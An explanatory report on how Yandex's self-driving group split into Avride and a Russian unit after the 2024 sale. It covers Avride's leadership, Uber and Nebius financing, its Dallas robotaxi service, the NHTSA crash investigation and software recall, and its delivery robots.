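# Yandex's self-driving group and Avride: who leads each part since the split, and what each has deployed

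## The Yandex self-driving group under Dmitry Polishchuk, and how it was divided

Yandex Self-Driving Group (Yandex SDG) was the unit of the Russian internet company Yandex that developed self-driving cars and delivery robots. Since July 2024, two separate companies have carried on its work. The foreign part is now Avride, based in Austin, Texas, and owned by Nebius Group, a Dutch company that mainly provides computing for AI. Avride's chief executive is Dmitry Polishchuk, who had led the whole group from the start. Autonomous Vehicle International quoted him as chief executive when Avride launched robotaxi rides (self-driving car rides that paying passengers order through an app) with the ride-hailing company Uber in Dallas. The Russian part stayed with Yandex in Moscow, under separate management, and has its own robotaxi programme.

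The two share a history because Nebius Group, called Yandex N.V. until 2024, used to own all of Yandex, including the search engine and the taxi app. It was based in the Netherlands, while managers in Moscow ran the main subsidiaries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it decided to sell the Russian businesses. It signed the sale to a group of Russian buyers in February 2024, completed it that July and kept no stake in them. This sale, referred to here as the split, divided Yandex SDG in two.

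### From maps to a self-driving taxi

Polishchuk joined Yandex around 2008, worked on Yandex.Maps and Yandex.Browser, and in 2016 proposed to management that the company develop self-driving vehicles, according to ICT.Moscow's *The head of Yandex Self-driving Cars was included in the Business Insider* (2020). A company profile by Nebius (2024) credits him with 13 years leading mobile services, including mapping, navigation and the browser, and more than seven years leading self-driving development. These periods total more than 20 years, but he could have spent only about 16 at Yandex by then, so either they overlap or some of the 13 years came before he joined.

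Yandex.Taxi, the company's ride-hailing service, showed its first prototype on 30 May 2017, with Polishchuk as head of the project. The car drew partly on technology that Yandex had used in its other services for years, which Yandex (2017) listed as mapping, real-time navigation, computer vision and object recognition. The team added software for making decisions in city traffic. Polishchuk argued that dozens of companies were building driverless cars but few had the technology, the engineers and access to a market all at once. Yandex had that access through Yandex.Taxi. The declared goal was Level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, at which a car never needs a human driver. Yandex expected to start tests on public roads in 2018.

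Yandex began carrying passengers in August of that year in Innopolis, a new Russian city that grew up around a technology university. The service had two cars and about 100 passengers who had agreed to take part. They ordered rides through a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram and could travel only to set destinations, such as the university, the stadium and the business centre. Rides were free and a safety engineer sat in the passenger seat, so the service was closer to a public trial than to a robotaxi business. Yandex (2018) called it the first autonomous ride-hailing service in Europe and planned to later remove the safety driver (a person in the car who watches the system and can take over). Nebius nevertheless now describes it as Europe's first robotaxi and counts more than 65,000 passenger rides since 2018.

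In late 2019 the team began work on a second product, Yandex.Rover, a delivery robot for small and medium-sized packages. By September 2020 the robot was in commercial use in Skolkovo, a technology district near Moscow.

### A separate company, with and then without Uber

By 2020 the self-driving business was part of MLU B.V., a joint venture through which Yandex and Uber ran ride-hailing and food delivery. On 4 September 2020 the two companies agreed to separate it from the venture and own it directly, as Yandex Self Driving Group B.V., with Polishchuk as chief executive. CleanTechnica's *Yandex Restructures Self-Driving Vehicle Business* (2020), a reprint of the announcement, gives the terms. Yandex would put in $150 million, $100 million for shares and $50 million as a loan convertible into shares, and would also buy part of Uber's holding. That left Yandex with 73% and Uber with 19%,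 with the remaining 8% for the group's managers and employees.

The new commitment was more than twice the roughly $65 million Yandex had already spent on self-driving, about $20 million of which it spent in the first half of 2020. CleanTechnica also reports that Yandex's fleet of 130 cars had driven over four million autonomous miles on public roads in Russia, Israel and the United States. Yandex planned to introduce services in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tel Aviv next. Polishchuk hoped to see the cars drive safely through Moscow's rush hour within three to five years.

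On 31 August 2021 Yandex announced that it would buy Uber's shares in several of their joint businesses for $1 billion in cash. Both boards had approved the deal and expected to close it by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Yandex Buys Uber Out of Food-Delivery, Self-Driving Venture*. The deal covered Uber's 33.5% stake in three food and delivery services and its stake in Yandex SDG, which Intelligent Transport's *Yandex purchases Uber’s stake in delivery and self-driving businesses* (2021) puts at 18.2%, slightly below the 19% of the year before. Morgan Lewis (2021), the law firm that advised Yandex, said the deal gave Yandex full ownership of the self-driving business.

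The war did not prompt Uber's exit, since Uber had agreed to the buyout almost six months before the invasion. At the time, Yandex was consolidating businesses that had grown quickly during the pandemic. Uber has since returned to partner with Avride and invest in it.

Grubhub, a food-ordering company, was the American partner that left over the war. Yandex SDG's robots had made deliveries for it on US college campuses.

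### What the invasion of Ukraine stopped

Grubhub ended the group's robot deliveries days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, according to Gordon (2022), in *‘Russia’s Google’ wants to sell its Russian businesses and flee the country*. S&P Global's *Russia-Ukraine conflict* (2022) cites press reports that by 4 March Yandex had also halted its US road tests of self-driving cars. The wider expansion abroad, which had been going well in the US and other markets, went on hold, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex N.V. to reinvent itself after leaving Russia*.

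Besides the lost contracts, new export controls restricted sales to Russia of the advanced components that self-driving cars depend on. Staff were also leaving, and Gordon cites an August 2022 Bloomberg report that more than 10% of Yandex's 19,000 employees had gone.

Funding was the less visible problem. Profits from the Russian businesses had always funded the foreign projects, and Moscow now limited transfers of funds to parent companies in countries it classed as "unfriendly", including the Netherlands. Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024), which asked shareholders to approve the sale, warned that without a deal it might become difficult or impossible to keep financing the international businesses. Polishchuk's group therefore had a Russian connection that put off Western partners and was becoming less and less useful as a source of cash. This largely explains why the parent chose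 a full separation. Its board had considered and rejected milder options, including selling only a controlling interest in the Russian businesses.

### The plan of late 2022

By July 2022 there were reports that Yandex might be divided. Its co-founder, Arkady Volozh, had resigned as chief executive that June, on the day the European Union imposed sanctions on him (it lifted them in March 2024). In July the Russian business outlet The Bell reported that Volozh might give up control of the Russian business in return for the right to keep developing some of its projects abroad, according to a later account in Novaya Gazeta Europe. The list of projects was not yet complete. The Bell reported a fuller version in November, in which Volozh would receive licences to develop four businesses abroad: self-driving vehicles, cloud computing, the online school Practicum and the data-labelling service Toloka.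 Yandex N.V. might hold the licences, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's account of that report. Transferring any technology licences out of Russia would need Moscow's permission.

Yandex N.V. confirmed on 25 November that it was reviewing its structure. In wording that TechGraph reprinted with the company's 2022 results, it described developing the international divisions of the four services "independently from Russia" and giving up ownership and control of everything else. The company said in the same announcement, which Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes in Russian, that the four businesses would also keep working on the Russian market. The plan was therefore to have two self-driving businesses instead of one. Some English-language coverage took the announcement to mean that Yandex would move its most promising technology abroad, which was only partly correct for self-driving cars.

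Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that Volozh told employees at the end of December that he was leaving and would advise "four international startups". After the split, he returned to a formal post as chief executive of Nebius Group.

### The Avride name

The foreign part of Yandex SDG became Avride on 4 August 2023, when it opened a website under that name. Aris (2023), in *Yandex self-driving group rebrands its international division as Avride*, reported the change and noted that the Russian assets would include a test robotaxi service in Yasenevo, a district of Moscow, which the Russian division had announced that June. The future owners of the two parts were known in outline almost a year before the sale was complete.

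Sources give 2020, 2023 or 2024 as the year Avride began, and each year marks a different event. The team dates from 2016 or 2017. An agreement with Uber made it a separate company, Yandex SDG, in 2020. It took the name Avride in August 2023 and became independent of Yandex in July 2024. *Autonomously Moving People & Goods* (Smith, 2024) says the business emerged under its new name in 2024, which is the right year for the break with Russia but a year late for the name. Yandex N.V. described Avride's operations in the United States, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea as they stood in December 2023.

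Only the Russian half of the self-driving group was sold. Avride has had the same Dutch parent throughout, which officially changed its name to Nebius Group on 20 August 2024 (Nebius, 2024). *New Self-Driving Taxis, Bots Testing in Austin* (Hope, 2024) makes a related error in describing the whole group as sold in February 2024 and then re-emerging inside Nebius Group.

### The sale of 2024

Yandex N.V. signed the sale agreement on 4 February 2024. The sale covered all the group's businesses in Russia and some in other markets, which together brought in more than 95% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2023. Yandex N.V. kept Avride, the cloud company Nebius AI, Toloka, the online school TripleTen, a data centre in Finland and some minority investments.

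The buyer was an investment fund with five participants. Senior managers of the Russian businesses held the largest share, 35%. The venture capital investor Alexander Chachava had 25%, and a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil had 15%. Two other businessmen, Pavel Prass and Alexander Ryazanov, had 15% and 10%. Russian rules required a seller from an "unfriendly" country to accept a discount of at least 50% on the independently assessed value.

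The most reliable figure for the price is 475 billion roubles, in cash and Yandex N.V.'s own shares. In February, Yandex N.V. put this at $5.2 billion, using the exchange rate of the day after signing. Its *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024), issued in July, gives $5.4 billion. The company did not explain the difference, but the exchange rate can account for it, since 475 billion roubles is $5.2 billion at about 91 roubles to the dollar and $5.4 billion at about 88.

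The buyers took a controlling stake in May 2024 and the last 28% or so in July. Yandex N.V., the seller, says it received about $180 million in cash for the final 28%, paid in Chinese yuan outside Russia, and 94.9 million of its own shares. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests from Russia* (2024) gives the price of that stake as $2.8 billion, which was the cash from the whole transaction. "All connections with Russia have now been severed," said John Boynton, the chairman of Yandex N.V.

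### Who received what

Yandex N.V. had about 1,300 employees across all its businesses after the sale, down from more than 26,000 in the group before it. Many of the 1,300 had moved out of Russia after February 2022, and the company had hired others locally. Nebius counted roughly 270 of them at Avride in July 2024, including about 200 engineers. Employees of the Russian businesses went with those businesses. Neither company has made clear how many of them worked on self-driving cars, or how many of Polishchuk's engineers had stayed in Moscow.

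The sale terms also bar the seller and its companies from recruiting the Russian group's employees, with some exceptions, for five years from the first closing, so until about May 2029. In the same period, they may not compete with Yandex's main businesses anywhere in the world. Avride may operate in any country except Russia and Belarus, as long as it does not grow beyond its original scope into one of those businesses. Ride-hailing is one of them, so an Avride taxi app might conflict with the clause, while supplying cars to another company's app looks safer. Yandex N.V. told shareholders that it did not expect the restrictions to hold back its plans. It described no matching promise by the buyers to stay out of Avride's markets, and TASS reported in February 2024 that Yandex planned to continue developing self-driving cars.

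As a general rule, intellectual property that the Russian businesses had created went with them to the new owners, but it is unclear how this rule was applied to code and patents. The Dutch company, Yandex N.V., received only temporary licences, for various fixed periods in 2024. This was much less than The Bell had reported in 2022, when Volozh was supposed to use licences to build the four businesses abroad. Yandex N.V. listed the loss among the risks of the deal and told shareholders that its "core intellectual property asset" was now its staff, who would have to develop new technology.

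Nobody has published how the rule worked for self-driving software. Polishchuk's team had written the software over seven years, much of that time in Russia, but for a legally Dutch company. Whether a program or patent counted as a Russian business's creation would depend on which subsidiary employed the engineers and which one held the rights, and the sale documents contain no list of such programs or patents. Avride may have kept some of the older code, or it may have had to give up all of it when the temporary licences ran out.

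The best evidence on whether Avride lost the right to its old code is a later statement in Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), the company's annual report for 2024. In it, Volozh told shareholders that the team had "rebuilt Avride's entire tech stack", meaning all the software and equipment its vehicles run on. A company that had lost the right to its code would be expected to rebuild, but it might also do so for technical reasons, and Volozh did not give the reason. In July 2024 Nebius explained how its cloud service was replacing inherited software and how Toloka was building a new platform from scratch, with dates for both, but it gave no such account for Avride.

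The division of the vehicles is the least documented part of the split. The Yasenevo pilot stayed in Russia, and cars and robots elsewhere probably stayed with the part of the group that was operating them. No inventory has appeared, so the size of each side's fleet on the day of the split is unknown. Avride's original fleet soon mattered much less because, as Hope reported, by July 2024 the company was testing in Austin with electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars instead of the Hyundai Sonatas used in the Yandex years.

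The Russian company kept the Yandex name, and the Dutch side had to stop using it by the end of July 2024. Neither side alone can claim the group's driving record from before the split. When Nebius introduced Avride to investors that month, it cited 22 million autonomous kilometres and more than 200,000 food deliveries by vehicles that the Avride team had developed. Those totals include the years before the split, when Yandex SDG did much of its testing in Russia, so they are a poor measure of what Avride had done by itself.

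## Avride's leaders, owner and partners

Dmitry Polishchuk stayed on after the split as chief executive of Avride, the foreign half of the group. He still held the post when Avride's cars began carrying Uber passengers in Dallas in December 2025, and there is no sign of a change since then.

Polishchuk has described Avride's aims only broadly in company announcements. When Avride raised money in October 2025, he said it had "a clear vision and a strong plan" for making autonomous transport part of everyday life, according to Nebius' *Avride secures strategic investment and other commitments of up to $375 million* (2025). Nebius was more specific, saying that Avride develops cars and delivery robots side by side so that advances in one can improve the other. Avride inherited this pairing from Yandex SDG, though Nebius called the approach unique in the industry.

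Sergei Kirillov, Avride's chief commercial officer, told Koetsier (2026), in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of*, that the Dallas service is mostly a way to learn and only secondarily a source of profit. Avride wants to find out what riders prefer, how they behave and what problems a larger fleet would bring. It plans to expand after that and is considering ten possible new markets.

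The plan depends on removing the safety drivers, which Avride intends to do in 2027. Until then it has to pay for a person in every car, as an ordinary taxi company does, as well as for the sensors and computers, so extra rides give it more experience but probably no profit. Kirillov estimates the whole market at more than $1 trillion and says it has room for several companies. That view favors Avride, which started well behind Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

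### Nebius as owner

Avride is independent of Yandex but is part of Nebius Group, whose chief executive, Arkady Volozh, co-founded Yandex. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Nebius (2026) listed Avride and the online school TripleTen as parts of the group. It listed the database company ClickHouse and the data-labelling business Toloka as companies in which it only holds stakes.

Nebius still includes Avride's results in its own, according to the notes to the figures in StorageNewsletter's *Nebius*. It stopped including Toloka's after an outside investment in the second quarter of 2025 left it without a majority of Toloka's votes. The same could happen with Avride if outside investors took a large enough share.

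Avride brings in very little of the group's revenue. Nebius had revenue of $981 million in the third quarter of 2026, $974 million of it from its AI cloud, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). That leaves about $7 million for Avride and TripleTen together. The first-quarter figures in BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* leave about $9 million.

Yicai's third-quarter growth rates imply that the remainder was about $15 million a year earlier, before the Dallas service opened. Avride's new income from rides was therefore too small to offset a decline elsewhere, perhaps in TripleTen's course sales.

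Avride's costs must be far higher than its revenue. *Driving Innovation*, an Avride company profile updated since the Dallas launch, lists "a few hundred engineers", compared with the roughly 200 that Nebius reported in July 2024. Koetsier reports that Avride also runs more than 200 vehicles. Even if the whole $7 million were Avride's, it would hardly pay the engineers for three months, let alone the safety drivers.

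Avride is unlikely to strain Nebius's finances. Yicai reported that the group expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, mostly to build up its computing business. The full $375 million that Uber and Nebius discussed for Avride in 2025 is about 1.4% of the 2026 figure. But Avride has to compete for attention with a cloud business that brings in nearly all of the group's revenue.

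### What Uber and Hyundai supply

Avride and Uber signed a multi-year agreement in October 2024, less than three months after the split. Hawkins (2024) reported in *Uber partners with ex-Yandex self-driving group for robotaxis and robot delivery* that it covers both of Avride's products. Avride provides the cars, the robots and their driving software, and customers order rides in Uber's main app and meals through Uber Eats. By October 2025 the robots were delivering for hundreds of restaurants in Jersey City, Austin and Dallas.

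This arrangement saves Avride the cost of finding passengers and building a ride-hailing app. It also makes Avride less likely to conflict with the non-compete terms of the split.

Avride depends on Uber's app to match passengers to its cars in Dallas, so a change in Uber's plans could leave the cars without riders. Avride's robots are less exposed because they have other customers, including the Japanese internet company Rakuten in Tokyo.

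Uber depends much less on Avride. It sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 and has since signed up more than a dozen developers, according to TTNews' *Uber, Nebius to Invest Up to $375 Million in Robotaxi Firm* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Waymo partners with Uber in some American cities and competes with it in others. Uber has also invested in or committed funds to the self-driving developers WeRide, Pony AI and Nuro and the carmaker Lucid. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects Uber to offer human-driven and driverless rides together.

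Hyundai is Avride's other main partner. The two companies announced an alliance in March 2025, and Avride aimed to build 100 driverless Ioniq 5 cars that year, according to Hawkins in *Hyundai teams up with Yandex spinoff Avride to develop robotaxis*. Dallas Innovates' *Amid Runup to Robotaxi Launch in Dallas, Uber and Nebius Invest $375M* describes a plan to develop and operate the vehicles jointly. Hyundai makes the electric car, and Avride adds the self-driving system.

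The alliance used the Ioniq 5, which Avride was already testing in 2024. The term "driverless" was premature, because the Dallas cars still had safety drivers in late 2026.

Avride needs a steady supply of suitable cars and would have to fit and test its equipment again if it changed models. Hyundai has also agreed to supply the Ioniq 5 to Waymo, so it is not tied to Avride's software. Hyundai had not invested in Avride by October 2025, when Avride told Bloomberg that Uber's investment was its first from an external partner.

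### The financing of October 2025

Uber and Nebius announced on 22 October 2025 that they would provide Avride with up to $375 million. The sum combined investments with commercial commitments, and part of it depended on Avride's progress, so the many headlines that called it a $375 million investment overstated what Avride had secured.

The announcement did not divide the $375 million between investment and commercial commitments, or specify what the commitments were. A commercial commitment is usually a promise to do business, such as buying a minimum amount of a service. Avride also declined to disclose Uber's exact contribution, TTNews reported, so Nebius's contribution can't be calculated.

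An Avride spokesperson said both companies would invest more if Avride reached agreed milestones, bringing the total to $375 million, but did not name the milestones. Nebius listed Avride's ability to complete the financing among the uncertainties it disclosed to investors. The $375 million was therefore a maximum, and Avride had less than that available at the start.

The $375 million was to help Avride expand its fleet to as many as 500 cars, develop its products and enter new places. That is $750,000 for each of 500 cars, many times the price of an Ioniq 5 even with expensive sensors, so cars are probably the smaller part of the spending, and much of the money must be for engineering and operations.

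Uber invested in Avride through a convertible note, which is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Unless and until Uber converts the note, Avride owes it the money on the agreed terms, and Uber owns no part of the company. The note's terms set the price at which the debt converts into shares. Such terms often tie the price to the company's value when it next raises money, sometimes with a discount for the early lender.

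The conversion price affects how much of Avride Uber would own. Suppose, using made-up figures, that Uber lent $100 million and converted all of it when Avride's existing shares were worth $900 million. The conversion would replace the debt with new shares, bringing the total value of Avride's shares to $1 billion, and Uber would own 10% of the company. If the existing shares were worth only $400 million, the same loan would buy 20%. Uber and Avride have not published the real price, interest rate or conversion date.

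Because of this structure, Nebius still owned all of Avride after the deal. It had brought in outside money without yet giving up shares or having to settle what Avride was worth. Uber gained a chance to share in Avride's success with more protection than a shareholder would have, since a failing company generally has to repay its lenders before its owners receive anything.

Conversion alone would probably not give Uber control of Avride. Even if Uber had supplied the entire $375 million as a convertible note, which it did not, it would own more than half of Avride only if the existing shares were worth less than $375 million at conversion.

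No conversion or further investment has come to light in 2026. Nebius' second-quarter accounts still include Avride's results, which indicates that Nebius had kept control. But Uber could have converted into a minority stake without changing that accounting.

Uber sold its stake in Yandex SDG before the war, so Avride's description of Uber as its first external investor is true only for the period since the split. If Uber converted its investment into shares, it would become a shareholder again.

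### How Avride presents its Russian origin

Avride acknowledges its connection with Yandex but does not emphasize it. In its company profile, Avride dates its beginnings to 2017 and says that many of its engineers worked on self-driving technology at Yandex, but it does not mention Russia. The October 2025 announcement left out Yandex as well, and described Avride as an American developer that had been building expertise since 2017. When Koetsier asked where the company came from, Kirillov answered that it was a new name in the market and was moving fast.

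Journalists have been more direct about Avride's origins. In 2024, Hawkins introduced Avride as the former Yandex self-driving group, which had taken a new name "after divesting from its Russian parent company". That description has the events in the wrong order, and the Dutch parent, not Avride, sold the Russian businesses.

Avride's ownership is the strongest answer to concerns about Russian control. TTNews noted that the buyers of Yandex's Russian business included wealthy Kremlin allies, but Avride stayed with Nebius, which kept no stake in Yandex. Volozh does link the histories of Yandex and Nebius, although he is no longer under European Union sanctions.

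The origin of Avride's technology is less certain. TTNews reported that Nebius owned the licences to develop self-driving technology after Volozh's separation from Yandex, but did not mention that the final terms made those licences temporary. Volozh's statement that Avride has rebuilt its technology suggests that it no longer relies on Yandex's, but the statement comes from Avride's owner, and no outsider has published a review of the code.

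Uber and Hyundai evidently consider Avride separate enough from Yandex to work with it. In the October 2025 announcement, Sarfraz Maredia, who leads Uber's autonomous mobility and delivery business, praised the technology and said he looked forward to bringing it to more markets. He did not mention its history. Grubhub, by contrast, abruptly ended its partnership with Yandex in 2022.

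## Avride's robotaxis and delivery robots in service

Avride's robotaxis serve one city, Dallas, and always have a safety driver in the driver's seat. The service opened in Uber's app on 3 December 2025. Avride also tests cars in Austin and in the Gangnam district of Seoul. Its delivery robots have been in commercial use longer and work in more places.

### A ride in Dallas

A passenger orders an ordinary UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric ride. If Uber offers an Avride car, the passenger can accept it at no extra cost or switch to a human driver (Alvarez, 2026, *Avride achieves 60,000 autonomous Uber rides and doubles service area in Dallas*). Avride's Sergei Kirillov told Koetsier that passengers "almost never decline".

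Avride fits each Hyundai Ioniq 5 with cameras, radars and lidars, which measure distances with laser light. Software on the car's onboard computers processes the readings and steers, accelerates and brakes while a safety driver supervises.

The first service area covered nine square miles across Downtown, Uptown, Turtle Creek and Deep Ellum. Alvarez reported that Avride had doubled the area by early June 2026 and planned to expand it again within months. Avride had completed more than 60,000 rides by then, or about 330 a day.

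Koetsier's interview with Kirillov, published on 4 November 2026, gives a total of more than 100,000 rides. But Kirillov spoke of roughly nine months of operation, so the interview may date from September. If Avride had reached 100,000 rides by early September, it averaged about 440 a day over the summer, a clear increase, but if it took until November, the average fell to about 260 a day.

Kirillov also said that around 92% of feedback was positive, which he called very good even by the standards of Uber's human drivers. Passengers who distrust self-driving cars can turn them down, though, so the ratings come from people willing to try one. The cars also had a safety driver, and a driverless service might get different ratings.

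### How many cars, and how many miles

Avride's fleet reached 200 cars in April 2026 (Awan, 2026), and Avride said then that it was adding dozens more each month (Carrier Management, 2026). Later figures suggest slower growth. When Avride recalled its software in August, it counted 223 cars that had used versions from before mid-July. Koetsier still gave the fleet as "200+" in November, less than half the 500 cars that the 2025 financing was meant to help pay for.

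Avride had listed 317 vehicles in the Texas vehicle registry by late May, compared with 577 for Waymo, according to Quartz (2026). The recall involved fewer Avride cars. It covered only those that already had the self-driving software, so the rest may have been waiting for their self-driving equipment.

The fleet had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles by early June 2026, including 1 million since the start of the year, and 2 million by the time of Koetsier's interview. These totals include testing as well as passenger rides. They must exclude most of the driving from the Yandex years, because Nebius cited 22 million kilometres (almost 14 million miles) in 2024.

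The published figures don't show how many of the cars carry passengers. Even 440 rides a day would average only about two per car across 200 cars, so either much of the fleet is doing other work or the passenger cars spend long periods without passengers.

### Why Avride wants to remove the safety drivers

According to Koetsier's summary, Kirillov argues that robotaxis won't be economically viable until they run without safety drivers. Passengers pay no extra for an Avride car, so higher fares don't offset the cost of having both a safety driver and self-driving equipment.

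Avride plans to go fully driverless in 2027. How much that would save depends on how many other people the service needs. Staff still have to clean and charge the cars, and driverless services usually also employ people to help stuck cars remotely. If one remote worker could look after many cars, the cost per ride would fall a lot. Avride hasn't published an estimate, so outsiders can't check at what fleet size the service would make money.

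Picking up and dropping off passengers is also harder than it sounds, according to Koetsier's summary. A safety driver can deal with a blocked kerb or a passenger waiting on the wrong side of the street, but without a driver, the software or a remote helper has to do it.

Other companies already run driverless cars in Dallas. Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 4 August, after nearly 150,000 riders had used it, according to its *From the road* (2026). Tesla introduced its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in the city in November (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Avride would therefore be at best the third company to offer driverless rides there.

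Texas has also tightened its rules with a 2025 law that requires companies to get state authorisation to run automated vehicles commercially. The state began enforcing the requirement when it opened a public complaint process for serious safety concerns, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

### The federal investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Avride's driving software on 6 May 2026. Its opening document, the *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and estimates that 200 vehicles used the software. The crashes caused property damage and, allegedly, one minor injury. In every crash, the software was driving with a safety driver in the driver's seat.

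Investigators reviewed video of each crash and saw Avride cars change lanes into nearby vehicles or into their path. They also saw cars fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the way. NHTSA wrote that this driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and that some of it might have broken traffic laws.

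The injury happened in December 2025, when an Avride car clipped the open door of a parked pickup truck, according to The Next Web. In other crashes, an Avride car turned into a van while changing lanes, and one hit a dumpster.

Avride replied that its cars had mostly been moving slowly and that other road users had caused many of the crashes, Carrier Management reported. It said it had made technical and operational changes in response to each crash. It also said its incidents per mile had fallen as the service grew, according to Alvarez. Avride's explanation is plausible for crashes in which another vehicle cut in, but it doesn't explain why a car would hit a dumpster or steer into a vehicle in the next lane.

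In August Avride acknowledged a software defect that could make its cars veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle beside them or keeping a safe distance from it. This could happen with so little warning that the safety driver had much less time to prevent a collision. Avride's recall notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), covers all 223 cars that had used the older software.

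Avride owns the whole fleet and changes the software itself, so the recall didn't take cars off the road for repair. Avride said that three updates, released between January and March 2026, had fixed the problem by restricting lane changes, and that the last had reached every car by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. Avride formally identified the defect only in August, after NHTSA had asked for more information and the company had reviewed its crashes, near misses and the occasions when the software had stopped driving.

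Another update warns the safety driver of a possible sideways collision. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August and aimed to finish by the end of the month. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, gives the same deadline.

The official documents differ on some details. Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents, not 16, and neither explained the difference. NHTSA described the affected software in its letter as any version older than the January update, while Avride treated the problem in its notice as fully fixed only with the March update.

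The recall also leaves much of the investigation open, because it deals with sideways movements, while NHTSA is also examining failures to slow for traffic and collisions with stationary objects. On 5 December 2026, a case register, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, showed the recall as the latest step and recorded no closure. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of NHTSA's process, after which the agency can close the investigation or move to a deeper engineering analysis. None of the ten newest investigations that NHTSA listed in early December concerned Avride, so the agency had not opened an engineering analysis in the preceding weeks.

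Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began checking whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had found happened after the update.

### What 80 crash reports can show

By 17 August 2026, NHTSA's data contained 80 reports of crashes involving Avride cars in self-driving mode. Companies named in an NHTSA standing order must report crashes on public roads that meet set criteria, according to a 2026 notice from the agency. The 80 reports are not comparable with the 16 crashes in the investigation, which NHTSA chose for what they suggested about the software's driving.

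The reports also include crashes that other drivers caused. Platform Aeronaut's copy of a June 2026 report from Dallas, *Report 31101-15554*, describes a pickup truck hitting an Avride car from behind while the car was stopped at a flashing red signal. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15391*, from the same month, an SUV moved without signalling into the lane of an Avride car travelling at 15 mph. Neither report records an injury, but both are Avride's own accounts, since the companies write the reports.

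One crash can produce several reports, so counting reports overstates the number of crashes unless duplicates are removed. The investigation's opening document, for example, lists 18 report numbers for 16 crashes because three of the numbers belong to versions of the same report.

Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which companies don't have to report to NHTSA. NHTSA points out that a company with more crashes than another may simply have driven many more miles. When it first released the crash data, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers". In 2026, IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports.

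Based on Avride's published mileage, its fleet had driven roughly 1.3 million to 2 million miles by mid-August, or about one crash report for every 16,000 to 25,000 miles. Human drivers never report many of their minor collisions, and such collisions are more common on city streets than on open roads, so a fair comparison would need data on human crashes of the same severity on the same kind of streets.

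Safety drivers make the figures even harder to interpret. When a driver brakes or steers in time to prevent a crash, no report is filed. The crash count therefore reflects the software and the driver together, while driverless cars would have only the software. The records of near misses and interventions that Avride examined for its recall would be better evidence for judging the 2027 plan than the crash reports.

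Kirillov told Koetsier that any company with cars on the road will have accidents, but that "we didn't have anything major so far". The opening document supports this if "major" means deaths or serious injuries. Kirillov did not mention the investigation or the recall in that answer, though a fault in every car in the fleet is a major matter for a company that wants to remove its safety drivers. He also said that Avride was close to or better than human drivers on some safety measures, but he would not disclose the figures until the company had enough data to support them statistically.

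In spring 2026 an Avride car hit and killed a duck in Austin's Mueller neighbourhood, and in April the company paused some of its testing there. The death raised local concern about whether the cars could detect small animals and, by extension, other small things in the road.

### How the delivery robots work

Avride's robots carry meals and groceries along sidewalks at up to 8 km/h (about 5 mph). They detect their surroundings with lidars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, and cross streets at crosswalks and traffic lights. A model that Avride introduced in October 2024 can run for up to 13 hours and has an Nvidia computer powerful enough for neural networks like those in self-driving cars, according to Domus' *Soon in Austin, Texas, small shipments will be delivered by these robots* (2024). It is made in a factory in Taiwan and has separate compartments for different orders and a front panel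 with animated eyes.

Avride maps a new area before starting deliveries there. In April 2026, it sent at least one robot to map the sidewalks and streets within a two-mile radius in Arlington, Virginia (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*). Deliveries started there in June.

The robots and cars share simulation tools, data analysis, cloud storage and some driving software. Avride's Artem Fokin told Auto Futures that running the robots commercially gave the company operating experience before its robotaxi service opened. Not all of this carries over to the cars, because a robot moving at 8 km/h can usually stop when it is unsure, whereas the crashes that NHTSA is investigating involve merging and reacting in traffic.

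### Where the robots deliver

Avride had 500 delivery robots and had completed more than 600,000 deliveries by late May 2026, according to Food On Demand. Distill Intelligence's *Avride's fleet of 500 robots passes 600,000 deliveries* reported that each robot averaged about ten deliveries a day. If that average applied to the whole fleet, the robots were making about 5,000 deliveries a day, more than ten times the number of robotaxi rides.

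Avride's robots began delivering for Uber Eats in Austin in late 2024, then in Dallas, and in Jersey City in February 2025. The busiest time is between 5 and 6 p.m., according to NJBIZ's *Uber Eats, Avride expand robot food delivery in Jersey City*. Arlington became Avride's fifth market with Uber. Avride said it had added robots there within three months but would not say how many, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026).

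Grubhub dropped the group's robots after the invasion of Ukraine but is now a partner again. Avride's Anton Shingarev told The Robot Report that more than 120 robots at Ohio State University complete over 6,000 orders in an average week and up to 1,600 on a busy day. Grubhub also agreed to test the robots in Jersey City. *Wonder's delivery robots move past pilot phase* (Cansler, 2026) reports that the restaurant company Wonder first tried the robots in Jersey City and extended the service to four markets a year later.

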